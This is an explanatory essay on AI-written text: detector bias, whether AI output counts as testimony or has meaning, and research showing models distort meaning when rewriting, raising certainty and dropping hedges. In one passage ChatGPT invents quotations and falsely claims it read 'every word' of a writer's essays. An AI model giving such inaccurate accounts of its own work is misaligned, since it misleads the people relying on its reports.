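AI detectors have been especially likely to mislabel the work of people writing in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays AI-written, but they made almost no such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. These detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Better detectors now make far fewer mistakes, but a teacher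 may still use a poor one or rely on instinct. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white teenagers. The survey did not establish how the teachers decided.

Disproving an accusation of AI use can take a lot of work. The New York Times reported in 2025 that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown got a zero for a practice cover letter because the instructor believed AI had written it. The student sent the department 15 pages of screenshots and notes showing how the draft had developed, and the university restored the grade. For a later assignment, the student recorded a long video of the writing process. Because the letter no longer counted as evidence of the student's work, the student had to supply evidence that was harder to fake.

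Other writers try to avoid suspicion by changing their style. The decline of "delve" in research abstracts may partly reflect honest scientists doing this. But people who want to hide their use of AI drop the same words, so honest writers who give them up lose useful words and probably won't avoid suspicion for long.

### Was the old signal fair?

Some of what readers took for ability was fluency, free time or help. Suppose an able applicant needs 11 hours to write a good English letter because English is their second language, while a less able native speaker with a helpful relative needs 7. If each is willing to spend up to 10 hours, only the less able applicant sends a letter, and the employer picks the wrong person. When AI cuts the time to 1 hour for both, the employer can no longer use the letter to choose between them, but it also no longer favours the native speaker.

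Research papers offer some support for this view. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, studied over a million authors and found that native and non-native English speakers became more alike in the range of words they used after language models arrived. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, though names are a rough guide to first language. The strongest evidence comes from Cowgill and colleagues, who found that AI made it easier to identify the experts among writers from non-English-speaking countries.

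However, employers on Freelancer.com seem to have valued tailoring more than fluency. Galdin and Silbert analyzed their nine questions separately and found that employers paid much more for proposals that engaged with the particular job, but no reliable extra amount for clear English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills. Many of the workers were in India or Pakistan. A careful worker with imperfect English could still stand out by reading the job post properly, but that advantage also disappeared once tailoring became easy.

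The signals that replace good prose may not be fairer. On Freelancer.com, employers turned to reputation, which newcomers don't have. About 71% of the workers who applied for coding jobs before ChatGPT had not yet won a job on the site. Reputation is also a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as track record explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Molnar reports that employers are relying more on recommendations from current supervisors and on contacts they meet in person. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that journal editors will give more weight to famous names and institutions, which could cancel out what non-native speakers have gained.

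Supervised work trials test ability more directly, but they take up the employer's time. Coding jobs on Freelancer.com attracted about 63 applications each after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, so an employer could try out only a few applicants and would need some other way to choose them. Checking facts takes less time than a trial when the facts are easy to look up. The software that ACL used could search for every reference in every accepted paper, leaving people to confirm only the doubtful ones. An author who happens to write like a chatbot would still pass such a check if the references are real.

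## Can AI-generated text convey ideas, or only copy information?

AI-generated text can give readers true and useful information, and a person can use it to express their own ideas if they check it and stand behind it. If nobody has done that, readers can still learn facts from it, but they can't safely infer what the sender believes, has noticed or has promised. Philosophers disagree about whether the sentences have meaning, but most of the practical problems would remain whichever side is right.

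### Two accounts of communication

One account, which Wilson and Sperber (2004) call the code model in *Relevance Theory*, treats communication as copying. A sender turns a message into a signal, and a receiver with the same code turns the signal back into the message, as in Morse code. The exchange succeeds if the receiver ends up with exactly the message the sender had.

English speakers usually talk about words as if they were containers for ideas, the linguist Michael Reddy (1993) argued in *The conduit metaphor*, first published in 1979. They speak of putting thoughts into words, getting ideas across and getting a lot out of a book. By Reddy's count, about 70% of English expressions for discussing communication rely on this metaphor.

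Reddy thought it was misleading and offered another, in which people live in separate walled plots and can only pass one another drawings. Alex, whose plot is wooded, makes a wooden rake and sends Bob a drawing of it. Bob's plot is rocky, so he makes the head from stone, finds it heavy, decides that the tool must be for digging up rocks, and ends up with a pickaxe. Bob receives a perfect copy of the drawing and still misunderstands it. He and Alex can find out what the other means only by sending more drawings.

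Reddy applied the same idea to libraries, in a passage that McCarty (2006) quotes in *problematic metaphors*. In Reddy's view, libraries hold only marks, and ideas exist again only when readers rebuild them, which takes skill. He thought that people who forget this come to believe that producing more signals means sharing more ideas. By his reasoning, a company's staff could send one another ten times as many words without sharing any more ideas.

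On the other account, the reader works out what a speaker means from evidence the speaker chose to give. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, proposed that to mean something, a person must intend an audience to believe it, and to believe it partly because they recognise that intention. He compared showing Mr X a photograph of his wife being too friendly with Mr Y and showing him a drawing of the same scene. Only the drawing means something in Grice's sense, because the photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if somebody had left it in his room by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the artist was trying to tell him something and not just doodling.

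Wilson and Sperber developed this into a theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means. Anyone who speaks to you is asking for your attention, so you can presume that the message is worth the effort of understanding, and that it is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. If a colleague tells you, "I've already written a third of the paper," the sentence would still be true if they had written half, but you conclude that they have written only a third, because otherwise they would have given a higher figure.

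The theory also implies that padding makes text less relevant, because readers have to work harder for the same information. Mary, who is allergic to chicken, asks her host what is for dinner. The host could truthfully answer "chicken" or "either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46". The second answer gives Mary the same information but is less relevant to her because she has to do arithmetic to get it.

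The two accounts have different implications for a text that no person composed. On the code model, it doesn't matter who chose the words as long as the text accurately copies an original. If someone gives a language model three facts, an accurate copy contains those three, and anything the model adds is an error, however well it reads.

On the inferential account, wording is evidence of what the writer means. Sperber and Wilson, in *A Deflationary Account of Metaphor*, describe writings as "traces of actions" by which someone openly tries to attract a reader's attention and convey something. If a model chose the words, they are mostly evidence of what such texts usually contain. Readers unaware of the model's role will draw the same conclusions about the sender as if the sender had chosen the words, and some of those conclusions will be false.

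### A three-line note and the email made from it

Suppose a manager types this note into a chatbot and asks for an email to a colleague called Dan:

> Leeds visit moved from 14th to 21st.
> Client's decision, wouldn't say why.
> Need Dan's slides by 17th.

The manager then sends the result without reading it:

> Hi Dan,
>
> I hope you're having a good week. Following a constructive conversation with the client, we have agreed to move our Leeds visit from the 14th to the 21st, which will give everyone more time to prepare.
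>
> I know how much work you have already put into the slides, and I really appreciate it. Could you send them to me by the 17th? I'll go through them carefully and let you have my comments before the visit.
>
> I'm excited about where this project is heading. If the new date causes you any problems, please let me know and we'll find a solution.

The email is six times as long as the note, and most of the extra material is about the manager.

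| In the email | Where it came from | What Dan may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The visit moves from the 14th to the 21st | The note | The visit is on the 21st, which is right |
| Slides due by the 17th | The note | He has until the 17th, which is right |
| A constructive conversation and a joint agreement | The model, in place of the client's unexplained decision | Relations with the client are good |
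| More time to prepare | The model | This is why the date changed, so the slides should be better |
| Appreciation of Dan's work | The model | The manager has noticed how much he has done |
| Comments before the visit | The model | He can send a rough draft and wait for corrections |
| Excitement, and flexibility about the date | The model | The project is safe, and he can ask for another day |

The most important fact in the note was probably that the client wouldn't explain the change. A colleague who knew that might have asked whether the client was having second thoughts. Dan has no reason to ask, because the email gives him an explanation.

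On the code model, the manager supplied three facts and Dan received two of them, plus a false version of the third. On the inferential account, even sentences that may be true can mislead him. The manager may well appreciate Dan's work, but Dan will infer from the thanks that the manager thought of thanking him, which never happened. The email's length also suggests effort the manager didn't make. Dan now has a written promise of comments, and if none arrive, he will reasonably feel let down by a manager who doesn't know about the promise.

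The manager could have avoided all this by forwarding the note. Having a chatbot turn it into two polite sentences with no new claims would have misled Dan very little. Or the manager could have read the long version, deleted the invented conversation, and decided that Dan did deserve some thanks. Those thanks would have been genuine even though a model suggested them.

### The argument that AI text is not testimony

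Much of what people know comes from testimony, meaning statements that someone stands behind and can be questioned about. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI text can't serve as testimony and that people shouldn't share it as if they had written it.

TsviBT starts by arguing that "text does not screen off thought", meaning that the thinking behind a text still matters even when the reader has the words. If an engineer who has inspected a bridge and a passer-by who has glanced at it both write "The bridge is safe", a lorry driver should rely only on the engineer's statement, even though the two are identical.

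Reputation matters because readers can't check most of what people tell them. They keep a rough record of who has been right about what, so they may trust one friend on mathematics and another on photography. Anyone who makes a claim puts that record at risk. TsviBT compares people who excuse a mistake by saying it was only AI text to people who falsify their accounts.

Readers also need to trace claims to their source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David is mistaking one source for two. AI text could make this mistake common. If five employees recommend the same supplier and all five pasted in an answer from the same chatbot, their manager will think there are five opinions when there is only one.

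Finally, readers can ask an author for an example, or ask which alternatives the author rejected and which parts the author doubts. Even a clumsy or partly wrong text is useful if its author was trying to express something true, because readers can ask questions until the idea is clear. Someone who forwards AI text without reading it can't answer those questions.

TsviBT advises people who use AI to expand their thoughts to share the prompt instead. That would have worked well for Dan, but it works less well when a text came out of a long exchange with a model. As one commenter pointed out, the reader couldn't reproduce the result without the rest of the conversation.

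TsviBT also claims that anyone who has investigated a subject properly could write something better than the AI text. This is doubtful, because a person can check a finding thoroughly and still write badly or have to write in a second language.

### Replies to the essay

Some commenters objected that most texts are about the world, and that readers care whether a text is accurate, not who produced it. This is true of a recipe or a train timetable. A model can also have a record of accuracy, as an encyclopedia can, so trusting its answers may be reasonable. But readers can use that record only if they know which model wrote the text and what the sender changed.

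Another commenter thought it was bad manners to pass off AI text as your own, whatever models are like inside. Having a human ghostwriter expand a rough draft would be nearly as rude, but that was never much of a problem because ghostwriters are expensive. This supports TsviBT's rule but weakens the reason given for it, because a ghostwriter has thoughts and their text still doesn't show what the client thinks. Audiences accept speechwriters because they assume politicians have at least read and approved the words, but the New Brunswick politician who read out a chatbot's remarks evidently had not.

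A person can also check AI text and adopt it. TsviBT partly accepts this, conceding that the objection weakens as the person changes more of the text. But the amount of change is a poor measure, because someone who checks every claim and finds nothing to correct can answer for all of the text without changing it.

In one case, a LessWrong author published a post written with the help of Claude Opus 4.1. It included personal statements, such as that the author had spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager and that this had been good for them. These statements worried a commenter until the author released the draft written before the model was involved. Two of the statements the commenter had picked out appeared there word for word, so they were the author's own testimony, but readers could not have established that from the finished post.

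Other commenters argued that there is some thinking behind AI text. One pointed out that GPT-5 writes code and corrects itself when given a research task. TsviBT replied that models may have the mental states needed for grammar and plain facts, but lack the deeper ones that produce new concepts. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so this reply is weaker than it was in 2025. The best defence of the essay's rule came from a commenter who argued that even if models do have minds, "LLM-generated text is not your testimony".

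### Does AI text mean anything?

Some philosophers and linguists go further and deny that AI text has any meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model has had no contact with the things words stand for, and so can't intend to refer to them. Their argument was about models trained only on text, but today's leading models also learn from images and sound. In the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Bender and colleagues argued that people are so used to looking for meaning in language that they find it whether or not anyone put it there.

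Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the same conclusion, mainly by arguing from ambiguity. In Toronto, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in London it may be about the trunk of a car. They argue that the speaker's intention decides which variety of English the sentence is in. Since almost any word could have meant something else, they think every sentence needs a speaker's intention to fix its meaning. They also argue that models have no such intentions, so nothing fixes the meaning of what models produce.

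Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people still learn from chatbots. They argue that readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it "ersatz meaning". Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can. The reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, not the sports equipment, because only the animal would answer the question, and so learns something true.

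Other philosophers have suggested that AI text inherits its meaning from the human writing a model learned from, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from Carson. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy is meaningful because the machine preserves what was on the page, and that a model does not copy in this way. The Leeds email, for example, did not preserve what the manager meant, whereas a photocopy of the manager's note would have.

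Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take the opposite view. They argue that words have their ordinary meaning by convention, whatever the speaker had in mind. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but says "rats" by mistake, has still made a meaningful statement, though a false one. In another of their examples, a doctor means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse has followed the instruction as written, although the doctor never meant to give it.

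Stone and Stojnić also explain why a chatbot's words count as words but a wave's marks in the sand do not. A model learns words from how people use them, and each word it chooses traces back through that use to whoever coined it. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output people treat as moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

In both the slip and the stray text message, however, a person was trying to say something in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the conventions of English apply because of this intention. Stone and Stojnić have a better example in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Most people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even when the speaker obviously meant Thatcher, which suggests that a rule of grammar overrides the speaker's intention.

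An example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggests that a speaker's intentions affect what a sentence means. Sita sees something stuck in a window and says that a bat is stuck there. She means the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false, because she meant the animal. Perhaps rules settle some parts of a sentence's meaning and intentions settle others, in which case the meaning of AI text would be partly indeterminate, but the text would not be meaningless.

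Stone and Stojnić's other reason is that critics need AI text to have meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included quotations that were not in her work and the claim that it was reading "every word". Critics can call those replies false only if the words had their usual meaning. This argument isn't decisive, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say the replies were false under the meaning Guinzburg gave them.

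The two sides differ less about what a reader should do. Both accept that people can get true information from a chatbot, and both doubt that it has intentions for a reader to discover. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree with both sides and hold that ChatGPT makes assertions and has beliefs, much as people do. If they are right, the Leeds email does have a speaker, but it is ChatGPT rather than Dan's manager.

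### If the reader makes the meaning

Gunkel (2025), in *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*, argues that AI text gets its meaning in the same way as all other writing, through readers' interpretation. He builds on the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued in 1967 that the author, as the one person who decides what a text means, is a modern European invention. People had passed on myths and scriptures for centuries without one. Nobody can ask Shakespeare what he intended by *Hamlet*, so readers interpret the play and then credit Shakespeare with their interpretation. Gunkel concludes that AI text frees readers from the author's authority.

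Gunkel and Reddy both think that readers create most of a text's meaning. But Reddy's reader is trying to rebuild what another person thought and can get it wrong, as Bob did with the rake. Gunkel's account suits novels better than the Leeds email, because Dan wants to know what his manager has decided and noticed, and his own interpretation can't settle that.

Authors are also useful because readers can hold them responsible for a text, whether or not they determine its meaning. When Deloitte's report turned out to contain invented references, the Australian government could ask the firm for a refund.

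Gunkel ends his essay by pointing out that readers can't be certain a person wrote it, since a model could have generated the name, the biography and any assurance he might add. The text alone can't settle the question, but a reader can write to his university or ask him to defend a paragraph, and an author invented by a model would fail that test.

### Which objections would survive a perfect model?

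Some of these arguments depend on what models are like. If someone showed that models have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument would fail, and so would the claim that no thought lies behind AI text. TsviBT also objects that models bluff about specialised subjects where a person would admit ignorance, but this objection weakens as models improve.

Models can also answer many follow-up questions, and a good model may explain a figure in a report better than the person who sent the report. But its answers can't show how confident the sender is, or why they thought the report was worth sending, unless the sender has provided that information.

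The remaining objections concern the sender. No model, however capable, could determine that the manager had noticed Dan's work without some evidence. A model with access to the manager's messages might guess correctly, but Dan would then be reading a well-informed guess about his manager while believing he was hearing from the manager.

A model also cannot stake someone's reputation without their consent, but people and organisations can give that consent in advance. A bank is responsible for its form letters, even though nobody wrote the particular letter a customer receives. Stone and Stojnić explain that such letters get their meaning from the people who designed the system and decided what it would write. Nobody decides what each sentence from a chatbot will say, so a manager who lets one write freely accepts responsibility for claims that no person chose to make.

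### When it matters who wrote a text

A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined a post containing a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the 2,000-digit number instead led back to itself without reaching 1, anyone with a computer could confirm that, and it wouldn't matter whether a mathematician or a model had found it.

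The other post collects accounts of how human rights abuses happened, from Vietnam veterans interviewed in nursing homes. If a model made these accounts up, they are worthless as evidence, even if every detail is plausible and similar things did happen, because their value depends on someone having been there. The commenter added that it makes no difference whether readers can tell real accounts from invented ones.

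Most texts fall somewhere between these examples.

| Text | What the reader relies on | How much the origin matters |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer can check | The check | Hardly at all |
| Assembly instructions | Whether they work | Little, if someone has tried them |
| A news report | A reporter who asked and looked | A good deal, since few readers can do the same |
| A job reference | The judgement of someone who knows the applicant | Almost completely |
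| A witness account | A person who was there | Completely |

A single text can also contain several kinds of statement. In the library notice from the opening section, a line giving the new hours would have been right or wrong whoever typed it, but the claim that early feedback had been positive could be true only if somebody had received feedback.

An account written with AI can still be testimony. A veteran could describe what happened, have a model put the story in order, and then read and correct the result. It would still be the veteran's account, and a historian could still go back and ask the veteran about it.

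## What changes when an AI rewrites or passes on a message?

When an AI rewrites a text, it usually keeps the topic and the main facts but often loses the writer's opinions, doubts and sources. How much changes depends largely on the request. Correcting grammar changes little on average, while a chatbot that drafts the whole text may also determine what the text argues. In several experiments, though, people understood an AI's plain-language version better than the original.

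### Essays written with a chatbot to hand

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55, chosen at random, a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI. The researchers then divided the chatbot group by how much of their text the chatbot had produced, checking people's own estimates against their chat records. Twenty-eight used it lightly or not at all, and 27 relied on it heavily.

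Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone, a relative rise that would turn 40%, for example, into about 68%. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone argued more from experience. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone were with theirs.

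Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays failed to convey their writers' actual opinions. The comparison can't show that, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong view about money may be more willing to leave the essay to a chatbot, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The questionnaire people completed beforehand covered AI and writing habits but not money, so the study has no record of the opinions the essays should have conveyed.

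Light users wrote essays similar in content to those of people who had no chatbot, and the two groups rated their own essays similarly. Light users mostly asked the chatbot for arguments, facts or feedback. One asked how money leads to happiness and eases stress, then used some of the points in an essay that began with the writer's own reservation that money is not the main factor.

### Student essays revised by people and by models

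A second experiment avoided the problem of people choosing how much to use AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

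The researchers measured the change with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between the lists for a draft and its revision shows roughly how far the content has moved. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards support for self-driving cars.

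One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their lasting disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This reversed the student's comparison, removed "perhaps", and left a conclusion that no longer followed from the reason given for it.

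The researchers did not count how often a model reversed a conclusion, and embeddings are a poor way to measure this. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" changes only two words, so it may barely change an essay's embedding, while harmless rewording throughout the essay may change it a lot.

The finding that models change meaning even when asked for minimal edits is also weaker than it looks. The "minimal" request was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which invites changes to every sentence. Asking for grammar corrections is a fairer test of light editing. Without the expert's comments, grammar requests moved essays by 0.039 with Gemini and 0.051 with GPT-5 mini on one embedding measure, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrites.

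On another measure, adding the expert's comments to a grammar request roughly tripled the request's effect. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models received advice about the argument along with an instruction not to change it. For the same reason, a person who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar and pastes in a supervisor's comments may get back a changed argument.

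### Reviews of scientific papers

People may take more care when their professional reputation is at stake. To find out, Abdulhai and colleagues looked at reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference, which they say forbade AI-generated reviews. Pangram, the detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers, classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai's team picked about 9,000 papers that had one entirely human review and one entirely AI-written one, and had a model list the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned.

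In their abstract, the researchers say the AI reviews' scores were a full point higher, but the averages they report are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 on a scale where 4 means a borderline rejection and 6 a borderline acceptance. The reviews differed more in what they discussed than in their scores.

| Comment | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the paper's clarity | 17% | 12% |
| Criticised its clarity | 14% | 6% |
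| Criticised its writing and presentation | 12% | 4% |
| Doubted that its results would apply more widely | 11% | 18% |
| Praised how easily others could reproduce it | 2% | 4% |

A conference organiser who mistakes an AI-written review for the reviewer's own view will learn less about whether people can follow the paper. A person who could not follow it is likely to say so, but a model can competently summarise a paper that most people would find confusing.

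The comparison doesn't show that AI changed any reviewer's mind, because different people submitted the two reviews of each paper. Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may already be more lenient or less expert. Some may not have read the paper, and so had no opinion for the chatbot to distort.

### From "may" to "is"

A specialist's choice between "may cause" and "causes" can be the most important part of a sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models preserve it. In one example, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind the breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, among other possible causes. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the note to say that the disease was definitely the cause, which could lead a doctor to treat the wrong condition.

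The researchers had five models paraphrase 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether one sentence in each pair sounded more certain than the other. To check its judgements, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, but GPT-5.4 mini matched their average judgement better than a typical participant did.

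| Task | Sentences whose certainty changed |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Rewrite it as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24–38% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 13–27% |

The ranges run from the best of the five models to the worst and include slight changes that many readers would miss. Most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Llama 3.3, however, weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. Four of the five models changed a radiology sentence's certainty less often when simplifying it than when paraphrasing it.

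Human journalists also overstate findings. When the same judge assessed news articles people had written about these findings, it found changed certainty in 23.9%, about half the best model's rate. The journalists may have known more than the one sentence each model received, so the comparison is rough.

Larger models have this problem too. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. Explicit instructions helped somewhat. When the models were told to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the average rate of change fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

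Models preserved certainty better in whole documents than in single sentences. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 research abstracts, and of 2% to 5% of the sentences in full radiology reports. In the abstracts, they strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because they have not checked this version of their method against human judgement.

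Summaries can also stretch a finding beyond the people or conditions a study covered. For example, a trial's finding that a drug helped its participants may become a claim that the drug helps patients in general. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when asked to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in a model's summary than in a human one. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

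When an AI drops a qualifier, the error is hard to notice because the sentence usually becomes shorter and easier to read. A reader who has only the summary can't tell that the original said "may" or "in this group of patients".

### A news item relayed 100 times

AI systems increasingly pass text to one another before a person sees it, for example when one assistant summarises a report and another summarises the summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a 195-word news item about a city spending $4.7 million on its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI. A fresh copy of the model received only the resulting message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

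On average, 8.8 of the item's 26 facts survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and the text barely changed after that.

| Kind of detail | How often it survived 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The city's name | Always |
| The city council | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| The result of the council's vote | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations, opinions and hedges | Less than 25% |

A single step removed half of the hedges and opinions, so these losses matter even to someone who asks for only one summary. The losses included a councillor's warning that the project would run over budget. Without that warning, the report reads like an announcement and no longer shows that the decision was disputed.

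The instruction accounts for much of the loss, though. Anyone told to pass on the important parts would leave out some details, and the text shrank to about 50 words. At the original's density, 50 words would hold fewer than seven of the 26 facts, so the relayed version contained more facts per word. It left out too much, unlike the email about the Leeds visit, which was padded. The researchers tested only one model with one instruction and didn't compare it with people doing the same task, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone asks a model to keep every fact. The shorter length doesn't explain why the model always kept the city's name but usually dropped the opposing view.

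Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text they had relayed. Some read the original, and others read a version that had gone through all 100 steps and then been rewritten for human readers. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, while readers of the relayed version answered 42% correctly.

Most of the second group knew the cost of the project (78%) and the share of residents in favour (88%), but almost nobody knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or which councillor had voted against it (1%). Those details had evidently dropped out of the text. Memory was not the problem, since these readers averaged 83% on the two questions they could answer, about the same as readers of the original did overall. They also noticed that something was missing and rated the story less informative.

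Readers rated relayed versions of two passages about artificial sweeteners more credible, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for a heavily hedged passage and 0.90 for an extremely assertive one. The researchers conclude that relayed text seems more credible and polished while telling readers less, but they measured recall on a different text, the library story, and report no ratings of polish.

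Readers can reasonably trust a calmer version of an exaggerated claim, but trusting a hedged claim more once its hedges are gone is riskier, because the evidence for it hasn't changed. In the relay, ten passages of widely varying certainty all drifted towards moderate confidence. Belem and colleagues similarly found that models most often strengthened the sentences that expressed the most doubt. Careful scientific and medical writing is full of such sentences, so a drift towards moderate confidence will often overstate its claims.

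Readers were more critical of the other texts. They rated a relayed discussion of a controversial speaker as much less fair to both sides than the original (4.46 versus 6.46), and found relayed personal posts less genuine.

The final rewrite for human readers also changed the emotion of messages. One post came from somebody terrified of moving to Seattle for a new job. After 100 steps, a model acting as judge still classified 96% of the versions as anxious. After a copy of Gemini was told to share the message with a human reader, only 27% were anxious and 55% were hopeful. A friend who received a hopeful version might not have known to offer help.

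### Rewriting that helps readers understand

Much specialist writing is already hard for its readers to understand, so they can learn more from a rewritten version even if it loses some detail. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) point out in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* that even summaries meant for the public can be hard to read. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has guidelines for such summaries, but many summaries don't follow them.

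The largest test is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), by researchers at Google. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a model had simplified while trying to lose as little information as possible. The 31 texts covered subjects such as medicine, law, finance and philosophy. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions, whether or not they could look back at the text. The gain is modest, and Google sells such models, but the experiment measured what people understood rather than how much they liked the text.

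*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports larger gains. The researchers had GPT-4 write a hospital discharge letter designed to be easy to follow, then tested how well people understood the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up from either that letter or a conventional one. The median scores were 4 for the AI's letter and 2 for the conventional one among 341 adults recruited online, and 4 and 3 among 791 medical and nursing students in Turin. They assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not truly random but unlikely to favour either letter. A doctor with time to write an accessible letter might have done as well as GPT-4, so the benefit may come from plain language more than from AI.

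Patients can also ask for a simpler version themselves. In the randomised trial *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, researchers asked an AI to explain a brain scan report in simple terms, as a patient might. People who received the explanation understood the report significantly better than those who read the radiologist's text.

Readers' confidence that they have understood is weaker evidence. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients compared radiology reports with ChatGPT's summaries of them. Only 26% were confident that they understood the originals, compared with 98% for the summaries. Radiologists thought that 83% of the summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well, so almost every patient felt sure of having understood even though about one summary in six was rated lower.

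Plainer text doesn't suit everyone. Keenan and colleagues suggest that their highly educated readers wanted research blogs somewhat more technical than those GPT-4 had written. Researchers may still welcome some AI editing of papers in their own field. Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language technology papers, and 20 experts in the field compared 200 of the edited passages with the originals. On average, the experts found the edited versions clearer and more exciting, with smaller or uncertain differences in authenticity and trustworthiness.

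The experts gave ratings and answered no questions about the content. Miletić and Falk also found that models often removed references when improving a passage. Names and dates in brackets make a paragraph harder to read, so some of the gain in clarity may have come from deleting the sources a reader would need to check the claims.

### Translation and writing in a second language

Translation is arguably the most useful kind of AI rewriting, since many readers would otherwise get nothing from the text. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in 2019 that a new machine translation system on eBay had increased exports through the site by 10.9%. Customers evidently learned enough from the translated listings to buy the goods.

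Errors matter more in medical instructions. In 2021, Breena Taira and colleagues asked volunteers to check 400 Google Translate versions of instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. Overall, 82.5% kept the original meaning, but the rate was 94% for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile". Patients would notice that mistake, but not a wrong dose or a missing "not". The system tested is much older than today's models, so the results are more useful as a warning that quality can vary by language than as a measure of current quality.

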